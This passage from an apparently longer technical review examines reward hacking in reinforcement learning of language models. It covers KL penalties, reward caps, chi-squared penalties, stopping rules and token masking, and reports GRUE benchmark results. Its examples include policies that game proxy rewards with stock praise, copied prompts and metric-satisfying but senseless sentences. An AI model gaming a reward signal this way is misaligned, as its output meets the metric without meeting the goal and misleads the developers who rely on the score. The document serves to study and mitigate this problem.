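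The cap in the last row has the same effect on the exploit as doubling β to 0.2, while leaving the incentive for improvements below the cap unchanged. It nearly eliminates the rare exploit, but the common one still makes up most of the policy's output, because even half a point of extra reward outweighs the KL penalty on something the reference model does 1% of the time.

Token masking excludes a different set of exploits, since a rare response can consist entirely of likely tokens. For example, a sequence of twenty tokens that each have a probability of one half has a probability of about one in a million, but a top-p mask at 0.9 would permit every token in it.

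### Heavy-tailed errors

The worked example has a single exploit with a fixed advantage, but a real reward model might overrate some responses slightly and others enormously. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

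A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−ax) with a > 0, as it does for a power law. It is light-tailed if that chance falls at least as fast as some such exponential, as it does for the normal distribution.

The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference model almost all the time. Once in every t responses, it gives one whose proxy reward is above t. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, however large t is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

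| t | KL if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it is exp(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep its gain in proxy reward while its divergence shrinks towards zero. The same construction works for a gain of 10 or 1,000, so no value of β rules it out. In the closed-form optimum, Z is infinite and there is no best policy. The true reward barely changes, since nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

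The result can be much better when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. Independence matters because exp((true reward + error)/β) then splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so favouring large errors does not work against favouring real quality.

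Independence is a strong assumption, and the guarantee can fail under relaxations that seem mild. In one counterexample, true quality follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The proxy makes errors only on middling responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, and these errors average zero with a variance of 4. Very high scores come almost entirely from overrated middling responses. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to zero, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality.

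Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which kind of tail their scores have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

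The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 nats of divergence. This suggests that unlimited reward for almost no divergence isn't a practical danger with these two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and other reward models may behave differently.

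Gao and colleagues observed the true reward falling during optimization, which light-tailed errors would not cause if they were independent of response quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, and that the features a policy uses to earn undeserved reward also make its responses worse.

### What a reward cap adds

Capping each response's reward removes the heavy upper tail, so the policy can no longer raise its average reward through very rare responses with extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues therefore list a bounded reward among the ways to prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

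The reward cap has to apply to individual responses. If developers pass the average reward through a bounded function such as a sigmoid, the policy can saturate that function with a few extreme responses and then reduce its KL divergence towards zero. Kwa and colleagues expect that adjusting β to maintain a fixed KL target would also fail under heavy-tailed error, because the policy would use the permitted divergence to make a small number of exploits more extreme, with little or no gain in true reward.

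Kwa and colleagues also give an example where capping rewards removes differences that matter a great deal. A stock-trading agent's actual profits are heavy-tailed, and clipping its rewards in training can leave it with no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Clipping is less of a concern when the largest scores are mostly errors.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

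In the worked example with a β of 0.1, the rare exploit's share grows about 22,000-fold, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.19 nats. The divergence stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly as the ratio becomes large.

*Correlated Proxies* argues for chi-squared divergence instead, which is the average of π(y)/ref(y) − 1 over the policy's responses. For the same policy, it is 464.

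The argument starts from a proxy that has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour. Training can break this correlation by moving the policy to behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. For any policy that avoids behaviour the base policy never shows, the theorem gives

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ],

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of its rewards. With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. For the policy in the worked example, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 13 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

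This bound doesn't require training to have reached an optimum, so in principle developers could apply it to any checkpoint. But it soon becomes uninformative for whole responses, because chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1. A policy that has moved by 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence above 22,000. For the bound to be informative, its proxy reward would have to rise by 89 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.8, or by about 21 with a correlation of 0.99.

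The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* compared the two penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. These are the median true rewards over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method:

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
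| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The chi-squared policy gained 0.57 over the base policy and the KL policy gained 0.44, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The chi-squared results were more consistent across seeds. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on this work, Laidlaw likewise says the KL penalty "seems to work okay" in current practice.

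A second proposal, from *Correlated Proxies*, matters more for agents that act over many steps. It penalises changes in the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. A penalty on each action can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's action probabilities but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

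In that simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, the base policy scored −72.6 and a policy trained without a penalty scored −599. Penalising action probabilities gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared, no better than the base policy. A chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure gave −47.6. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, penalising action probabilities is equivalent to penalising the occupancy measure.

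Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which studies training on a fixed set of human comparisons. A reward model trained on the reference model's responses is least reliable on responses the reference model rarely gives. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty can let the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the two expressions equal about 22,000 and 11. By their formula, the exploit that starts at 1% in the worked example would end at about 9%, compared with 99.6% under KL alone.

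The stricter limit applies equally to good responses that the reference model rarely gives. Huang and colleagues accept this drawback because the comparisons contain little evidence about such responses. They prove that, with this limit, their method can perform nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. The guarantee requires a model able to represent the optimal policy, and the best β depends on quantities that developers don't know.

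A stronger objection is that the improvement developers want may be farther from the reference model than the exploit is. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small gridworlds. For each of ten random seeds, the researchers trained one policy on the true reward and one on the hackable reward, and kept a safe starting policy for comparison. They looked for a penalty weight that would score the true-reward policy above the other two. With a KL penalty on occupancy measures and one method of choosing actions, such a weight existed for every seed in one gridworld and for none in the other three. With another method, it existed for four seeds in one gridworld, five in another and none in the remaining two. Where no such weight exists, the penalty can't suppress the exploit without also suppressing the improvement.

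### A stopping rule that prevents decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. The paper represents each policy by its occupancy measure, so expected reward is a weighted sum of state-action frequencies. Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest, and the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ by some angle.

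At the start, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. An action's frequency can't fall below zero, so once training has eliminated an action, it must continue along a boundary. Its path then bends away from the proxy's direction, and may bend far enough for the true reward to start falling. The proxy reward also rises more slowly after each bend, so the slowdown indicates how far the path has turned.

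Suppose developers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The true reward cannot fall while the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible rate of gain.

With a θ of 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy reward is rising at less than half its steepest rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. Under ordinary training, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings. This never happened with the stopping rule, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss arises because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could begin to fall,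 even though most of them would still be rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

If the assumed angle θ is smaller than the real one, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data used to train the reward model.

For a language model answering a single prompt, the cosine of this angle is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over all possible responses, weighted equally. Nearly all possible responses are gibberish, which rarely appears in reward models' training data, so a reward model could be accurate on ordinary text and still have a very large angle. *Correlated Proxies* avoids this problem by weighting each response by its probability under the base policy, but its guarantee weakens as the trained policy moves away from the base policy. Measuring the distance between policies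 is also much easier with 512 states than with 10^470 possible responses.

### How the KL budget depends on the amount of data

None of these results gives a practical value for the KL budget, the divergence at which developers should stop or hold the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy with a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons to learn from, the gain in true reward is at most

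σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. A policy that diverges by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so even a policy that finds the best relevant response among them gains only about as much as the largest of 2pM random draws. Beyond a budget of about ln(pM), the comparisons provide no information to guide further divergence.

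The budget grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. If every response were relevant to every prompt, the budget would be 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. That 500-fold increase in data would raise the maximum gain by only 37%. Doubling the data would justify about 0.7 nats more divergence. In practice p is unknown, so the formula is more useful for adjusting an existing budget than for choosing the first one.

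In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and smaller proxy models learned from them. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest true reward reached with each amount of data, M. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, ln M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%. The data therefore hardly distinguish between the first two. These fits describe the height of the peak, so they support the advice on where to stop only indirectly.

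The experiments also used no reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, then either picked the one with the highest proxy reward or reweighted them using the closed-form optimum. Best-of-n sampling with 8,192 responses reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats from the original model. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in the whole test, whereas reinforcement learning can make such a response more common after the policy finds it.

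### Before training reaches the optimum

Most of these calculations describe the best possible policy for a given objective. Training usually stops before reaching that policy, and Korbak and colleagues note that a real network may be unable to represent it. The worked example can therefore be too pessimistic. A policy also has to sample an exploit before it can learn from it. Over the 2 million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues used, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about twice on average if its probability never changed, so a run could miss it.

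The example can also overstate the protection. An exploit may have milder forms that are much more common, and each one that training reinforces can make the next more likely. Some training programs also use a different penalty from the one in the formula. GRPO's penalty follows the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. With an advantage of 1 and a β of 0.1, an exploit that depends on a single choice has a share of about 90% at the optimum under this penalty, whether it starts at 1% or at one in a million, so almost no protection against rare exploits remains. GRPO's rescaling of rewards, which this calculation ignores, would raise the share further.

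One bound covers the whole course of training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a checker that accepts or rejects each answer, and a policy that starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient in continuous time. Under these conditions the penalised objective never falls, so the KL divergence is at most (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of answers that the checker accepted at the start and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The probability of exploits can therefore change by at most √(KL/2).

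If the checker accepts half the answers at the start and β is 0.1, the KL divergence can reach 5 nats. The limit on the change in the exploit rate is then 158 percentage points, which rules out nothing because a rate can't change by more than 100. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points would require a β of 25. Even this guarantee holds only approximately, because real training has sampling noise and finite steps.

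Moya and colleagues also prove that a method relying only on the policy and the checker's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer exploits without a loss of correct answers. If two versions of a task differ only in that the correct answers and the accepted exploits are swapped, the checker accepts the same responses in both, so the training record is identical and the method makes the same update. An update that reduces exploits in one version therefore reduces correct answers in the other. This result applies to KL penalties, and the same reasoning covers masks and reward caps that use no further information.

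The proof rules out a single guarantee that covers every possible task, but a restraint can still work well on a particular one. A KL penalty helps if exploits are rare under the reference model and good answers are not. Developers have to check whether that is true of their task, which requires evidence about correctness from outside the training signal. Moya and colleagues obtain this evidence by auditing some of the accepted answers.

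## The GRUE benchmark: KL penalties and token masking compared

Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced NLPO along with GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark for testing it against PPO. They also released RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models with PPO, NLPO and two older algorithms. For one of GRUE's seven tasks, continuing film reviews, they report runs with a KL penalty alone, a mask alone, both and neither, so the two restraints can be compared directly.

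### Tasks and metrics

| Task | What the model writes | Some task metrics | Naturalness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A positive continuation of a film review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity |
| CommonGen | A sentence using all the given words | CIDEr, share of words used | SPICE |
| CNN/Daily Mail | A summary of a news article | ROUGE, factual consistency | BERTScore |
| ToTTo | A sentence describing highlighted table cells | PARENT, SacreBLEU | BLEURT |
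| WMT-16 | A German translation of an English text | SacreBLEU | BERTScore |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | ROUGE | BERTScore |
| DailyDialog | The next reply in a conversation | METEOR | BERTScore |

CIDEr, SacreBLEU and METEOR, like ROUGE, measure how much the output's wording overlaps with human-written text. PARENT also counts wording that matches the table. SPICE compares the objects and relations that two sentences mention, while BERTScore and BLEURT compare texts with a neural network. Only perplexity measures fluency without comparing the output to a human-written answer, so on six of the seven tasks a high naturalness score mainly indicates similarity to such an answer.

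The researchers used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to write the film reviews and T5-base (220 million) for the other tasks. Each reinforcement learning run optimised one reward, and the researchers then scored the result on the full set of metrics, so damage that one metric doesn't detect may show up in another. Some runs started from the pretrained model and others from a model already trained on example answers (a supervised start or warm start). In both cases the starting model was also the reference model for the KL penalty.

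### Film reviews with and without the KL penalty

In the IMDB task, the model received up to 64 tokens of a review and wrote 48 more. The proxy reward was a classifier's score of how positive the continuation was. The results are averages over five random seeds, and the runs with a KL penalty used a KL target of 0.1. The last column is the ratio of distinct bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) to all bigrams.

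| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained GPT-2) | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| Supervised, on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 0.201 |

Without the KL penalty, both algorithms learned to produce stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!", regardless of how the review began. Perplexity rose by more than nine points, and the ratio of distinct bigrams fell by about a third.

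The mask did not prevent this. NLPO without a KL penalty ended with a perplexity half a point below PPO's, but each figure varied by about 1.8 points between seeds. Stock praise consists of common words in a common order, so a mask that removes unlikely tokens leaves nearly all of it available. Each refresh also adapts the mask to the phrases that training has made common.

The KL penalty worked much better, though it also limited the gain in sentiment. With the penalty, PPO raised sentiment about a third as much as it did without it, and raised perplexity about a sixth as much. Some stock praise remained, as when NLPO with the penalty continued a review of Al Pacino's Shakespearean acting with "Highly recommend. Highly recommend!" and two uses of "a must see".

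Tighter targets lowered the sentiment score further. With a target of 0.02, PPO reached a sentiment of 0.546 and a perplexity of 33.1. With 0.05 it reached 0.594 and 33.8, almost the same as with 0.1. NLPO's sentiment was 0.564, 0.582 and 0.611 at targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, while its perplexity stayed between 33.5 and 33.8.

The formula for the KL controller uses the divergence at a single token, so a target of 0.1 allows about 4.8 nats over a 48-token continuation. The researchers tested no targets between 0.1 and no limit at all. A target of 0.2 or 0.5 might have allowed considerably more positive reviews with little loss of fluency.

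Perplexity also somewhat favours the KL penalty here. GPT-2 both computed the perplexity and served as the reference model, so a penalty that keeps the policy close to GPT-2 should lower this score almost by construction. Human ratings are a more independent check.

### What human raters noticed

Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 continuations from every model for coherence and for positive sentiment.

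| Text | Coherence | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-written review | 4.13 | 3.01 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| Supervised | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.41 |

Removing the KL penalty lowered coherence by 0.30 for PPO and 0.33 for NLPO. Ramamurthy and colleagues found both drops statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.013) using Tukey's test, which compares all pairs of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. PPO and NLPO differed by only 0.03 in coherence with the penalty (p = 0.9), and their averages without it were the same to two decimal places.

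These ratings can't rule out a small benefit from masking. A gap had to be close to 0.3 to count as significant, and the raters agreed only weakly, with agreement scores for coherence between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the same ratings did detect the effect of removing the KL penalty.

The raters also found the unpenalised reviews much more positive. The policies had therefore learned to produce the positive sentiment that the classifier was meant to measure, but had lost some coherence, which it didn't measure. Whether a gain of 0.8 points in sentiment justifies a loss of 0.3 points in coherence depends on what the developers want. If the system is supposed to continue a particular review, praise that ignores the film is presumably a failure.

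### Mask strictness and refresh rate

Ramamurthy and colleagues varied p, the share of probability that the mask keeps, while leaving the KL penalty on. The last row is plain PPO.

| p | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 32.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.588 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 | 32.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1 (PPO) | 0.605 | 33.5 |

A strict mask mostly reduces what the policy can learn. At p = 0.1 the mask often permits only a single token, leaving little to explore, and the sentiment score was 0.058 below the best result. Fluency hardly changed, with perplexity between 32.4 and 32.7 at every setting of p below 1. The best mask improved on PPO by 0.032 in sentiment and 0.8 points in perplexity. Variation between seeds would not readily explain a difference that large, but it is the best result from several mask settings the researchers tried.

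The interval between refreshes, μ, also worked best at an intermediate value. Sentiment was 0.594 with a refresh after every update, 0.622 after every 10, 0.637 after every 20, and 0.603 after every 50. Since a run had only 50 updates, the last setting kept the original mask throughout, and its result was nearly identical to PPO's. A fixed mask based on the pretrained model therefore gave almost no improvement over the KL penalty alone.

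NLPO's headline score of 0.611 and its score of 0.637 in these ablations both come from runs with a p of 0.9 and a KL penalty. The refresh interval, μ, probably explains most of the difference. The settings listed for the IMDB runs include a μ of 5, and 0.611 falls between the ablation results for 1 and 10. The listed discount factor, which determines how much of the final reward reaches earlier tokens, also differs (0.99 against 0.95 in the ablations). It probably had little effect, because PPO, which has no refresh interval, scored almost the same in both sets of runs, at 0.602 and 0.605.

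NLPO's lead over PPO depends on which score is used. The lead is 0.009 in the first comparison, which is less than the variation between seeds, and 0.032 in the second.

### Cases where masking helped

The benefit of masking was clearer when the reward came from a weaker classifier. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 reviews and used each as the proxy reward.

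| Reviews used for the classifier | PPO perplexity | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.9 ± 1.4 | 33.5 ± 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 36.0 ± 2.2 | 33.4 ± 0.4 |
| 20,000 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 32.7 ± 0.6 |

With the two weaker classifiers, PPO produced less fluent text and varied much more between seeds, while NLPO changed little. Sentiment was about the same for both algorithms at 2,000 reviews and slightly higher for NLPO at 10,000. PPO's ratio of distinct bigrams was higher with the weaker classifiers than with the full one, so its extra perplexity probably came not from repetition but from odd word choices, which a mask is well suited to preventing.

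In other comparisons NLPO was less stable than PPO. Its sentiment score varied between seeds by nearly twice as much at all three KL targets in the sweep. The paper's claim that NLPO is more stable holds for fluency in some settings, but not for the reward.

Results on a second English-to-German translation dataset, IWSLT 2017, also favour NLPO. The supervised model had a SacreBLEU score of 0.337. Further training with PPO lowered the score with all four rewards, to between 0.291 and 0.332. NLPO raised it to between 0.343 and 0.346 with three of the rewards and lowered it to 0.323 with the fourth, BERTScore.

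BERTScore was the most troublesome reward when training began without a supervised start. PPO's average translation shrank from 18.7 tokens to 11.6, and its SacreBLEU score fell from 0.308 to 0.174. Its BERTScore also fell, so this looks more like failed training than successful reward hacking. NLPO's translations averaged 17.2 tokens and scored 0.291 on SacreBLEU. On WMT-16, with the same reward and no supervised start, PPO scored higher than NLPO on SacreBLEU, at 0.347 against 0.323.

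After supervised training on news summaries, NLPO scored 0.015 to 0.018 higher than PPO for factual consistency with the article, depending on the reward. On ToTTo, a model with 220 million parameters trained with NLPO scored higher than every other entry on the leaderboard, including some with 3 billion or more, but its best PARENT score was only 0.001 above PPO's (0.596 against 0.595). On CommonGen, NLPO had the higher CIDEr score under three of the six rewards, and PPO under the other three.

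Human coherence ratings for four of the tasks show how much depends on the starting model:

| Task | PPO | NLPO | Supervised | Supervised, then PPO | Supervised, then NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.46 | 3.49 | 3.51 | 3.45 | 3.48 |
| CommonGen | 2.84 | 2.00 | 4.39 | 4.14 | 4.25 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 3.94 | 4.03 | 4.25 | 4.21 | 4.30 |
| ToTTo | 2.75 | 2.25 | 4.59 | 4.57 | 4.58 |

When training starts from a supervised model, NLPO has the higher average on all four tasks. It also scores higher on the second quality that people rated in each task, such as common sense or correctness. The differences are small, between 0.01 and 0.14.

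The paper reports several of these leads as statistically significant, but some of the printed p-values can't be right. In a Tukey test with equal numbers of ratings per model, a larger gap must have a smaller p-value. For the quality of news summaries, the paper reports p = 0.009 for a gap of 0.013 between the two supervised-start models, but p = 0.394 for a gap of 0.227 between PPO and the supervised model. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence for NLPO than these p-values are.

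For models trained without supervised fine-tuning first, raters scored NLPO far below PPO on CommonGen and ToTTo, the two tasks on which the pretrained model performed worst.

### When the reference model is bad at the task

CommonGen gives the model a list such as "apron cut hat kitchen sausage" and asks for a sentence that uses every word. The pretrained T5-base mostly repeated the list. Its outputs included 91% of the required words, so they score highly on a metric that counts those words.

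In early experiments, policies trained from this model also learned to repeat the list. Ramamurthy and colleagues then subtracted 1 from the reward when the output shared word sequences with the prompt, but the trained policies still produced poor sentences. For the list above, the PPO policy produced "sausage in the kitchen on an apron." and the NLPO policy produced "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat".

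Training sometimes failed to raise even the metric it targeted. NLPO trained on CIDEr ended with a CIDEr score of 3.96, below the pretrained model's 6.20, while PPO reached 6.88. NLPO's output also used only about half of the required words. The deduction for copying may account for part of the drop, since copying had contributed to the pretrained model's score.

Policies trained without a supervised start showed similar copying on other tasks. On ToTTo, they strung together fragments of the table. On NarrativeQA, when asked who a character was, they copied the opening of the story, while the supervised model answered "a high school student".

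The ToTTo results also show that automatic metrics can miss the problem. NLPO had a higher PARENT score than PPO under three of the five rewards, but people rated its sentences 0.61 points lower for correctness and 0.51 lower for coherence. The paper's text describes CommonGen and ToTTo as more prone to reward hacking, but its summary table marks IMDB and CommonGen as easily hackable and ToTTo as not.

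Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the copying to the KL penalty. They argue that if the reference model writes nonsense, the penalty pulls the policy towards nonsense. A mask based on a copy of a poor policy has the same weakness. They addressed this by starting from a supervised model, which is a better reference. For PPO, coherence then rose from 2.84 to 4.14 on CommonGen and from 2.75 to 4.57 on ToTTo.

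Starting from a supervised model clearly worked, but the experiment doesn't show that the KL penalty caused the original failure. A supervised start changes both the reference model and the policy's starting point. The starting point could also explain the failure, because a policy that begins by copying rarely samples a good sentence to learn from.

The penalty was also very weak in the runs that failed. On CommonGen, β started at 0.001 with a KL target of 2. If the target applies to each token, a policy at the target would at first have lost only 0.04 points of reward over 20 tokens. β would have risen only if the divergence exceeded the target. In the film-review task, a policy at the target of 0.1 would have lost 0.48 points at the initial β of 0.1. The starting policy's behavior may therefore matter more than the strength of the penalty. Training a supervised policy with the pretrained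 model as its reference would separate the two explanations.

A good starting model did not end reward hacking on CommonGen either. Reinforcement learning raised the share of required words used from 94.5% to as much as 97.7%, but people rated the supervised model's sentences as more coherent. For the list above, the supervised model generated "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen," which omits the hat. After further training with NLPO, the model generated "A man cuts sausage in a hat on an apron in the kitchen," which satisfies the metric by including the hat but makes less sense.

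The KL penalty did not prevent a similar trade-off in summarisation. Without a supervised start, PPO trained on METEOR raised ROUGE-1 from 0.372 to 0.408, but the factual-consistency score fell from 0.654 to 0.527. With NLPO and the same reward, factual consistency fell to 0.578. After a supervised start, it rose above 0.72 with both algorithms. Human raters may not have noticed factual inconsistencies, because they only had to spend 15 seconds on the page and did not have to read the whole article.

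In one experiment, the researchers improved the proxy reward instead of adding a restraint. They collected human preferences on 417 pairs of CommonGen sentences and trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on part of the data. The new reward was METEOR plus the reward model's score divided by one more than the number of missing words, so a fluent sentence that left words out could not earn full credit. People preferred the resulting sentences to those from METEOR-only training in 682 of 1,269 comparisons (54%).

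### Whether a large vocabulary causes the instability

Ramamurthy and colleagues hypothesized that the number of possible tokens is a core cause of unstable training, so they designed NLPO with a mask that reduces that number from tens of thousands to perhaps a few dozen.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, measured how many of those tokens a language model is likely to choose. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on example conversations. After the first token of a response, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 tokens, 0.05% of the 32,000-token vocabulary, together had more than 90%. In such a model, a mask at p = 0.9 would usually remove only tokens that the policy seldom samples.

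Their training results also suggest that updates in this setting are fairly stable. PPO's ratio clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm without a value function, did better than PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, REINFORCE's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 67.6% for PPO. On conversations, the win rates were 37.9% for REINFORCE and 29.2% for PPO with one base model, and 55.3% and 32.0% with Llama.

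Ramamurthy and colleagues left REINFORCE out of GRUE because earlier work had found PPO strictly superior, so NLPO's leads are over PPO, which may not be the best baseline. However, the PPO model in the Llama comparison averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, against 47.2 for REINFORCE. That PPO run may have been unusually poor, which would exaggerate the gap between the two algorithms.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that earlier evidence of trouble with large vocabularies came from networks with random or weak starting parameters. The results from TrufLL, the early masking method, fit this account, because masking greatly helped a network that started with no language training. A pretrained model has already learned which words are plausible, so masking helps it much less.

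Rare tokens can still matter over a whole response. If the tokens outside the mask together have 10% of the probability at each step, an unmasked policy will sample about five of them in a 48-token continuation, and almost every continuation will contain at least one. A flawed classifier might reward some of these tokens, which may be why masking helped when the classifier had little training data. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study overoptimization, so their results are relevant to the vocabulary hypothesis but don't show whether masks reduce reward hacking.

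GRUE's ablations point to other sources of instability. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, often made the loss diverge. The discount factor had an even clearer effect. At 0.95, the first of 48 tokens receives only about 9% of the final reward, while at 1 every token receives all of it. Setting it to 1 raised perplexity to 41.0 for PPO and 43.7 for NLPO, about as high as in the runs without a KL penalty. Sentiment rose only to 0.651 for PPO and fell to 0.624 for NLPO. Neither the KL penalty nor token masking kept the text fluent at this setting, which Ahmadian and colleagues describe as the usual one for PPO in training on human preferences.

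Independent measurements would help settle how much the mask contributes. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), a paper on using paraphrases to uncover edge cases, discusses NLPO and PPO in an appendix. The appendix repeats the argument about large vocabularies and the expected gain in stability but gives no figures comparing the two algorithms.

### Applying the results to current models

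Both GRUE models are very small by current standards, and their outputs are short, from 20 tokens on CommonGen to 128 in translation. The film-review comparison still isolates the effect of the KL penalty well, because the researchers ran both algorithms with and without it on five seeds. It shows that a modest KL target can suppress a crude exploit that a top-p mask does not. The numerical settings are less useful today, because a target of 0.1 nats per token that suited GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier over 50 updates may be quite wrong for a larger model in a longer run.

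The older metrics also limit which kinds of hacking the experiments could detect, since perplexity and distinct bigrams would miss fluent exploits such as flattery. Modern reward models are less likely than a sentiment classifier to give the top score to a string of stock praise, so the exploits that remain are more often fluent. GRUE provides little evidence about whether a KL penalty or token masking prevents them.

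Weak reference models are now a less common problem in tasks that pretrained models already do well, such as summarising news. They can still be a problem when developers train a model on a skill it lacks, such as reasoning in a language it has rarely used.

Humans rated only the finished models. They found the text less coherent after training without a KL penalty, but their ratings can't show when coherence began to fall, or whether stopping earlier would have kept most of the gain in sentiment without the stock praise.

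## Experiments that measure the true reward during preference training

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human judges to measure the true reward. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model built from human comparisons, and took policies to different distances from the starting model. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Moderate optimisation made the summaries better. With more optimisation, the labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. The most heavily optimised summaries were ungrammatical complaints, such as one for a post about taking up gymnastics that ended with a plea to change a "policy".

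The KL penalty also affects how varied the output is. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues trained one model to write questions that provoke offensive replies from another. With a weaker penalty, the questions drew such replies more often but were more alike.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve takes a great many human labels, because the differences between neighbouring checkpoints are small. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. Their experiment had five steps:

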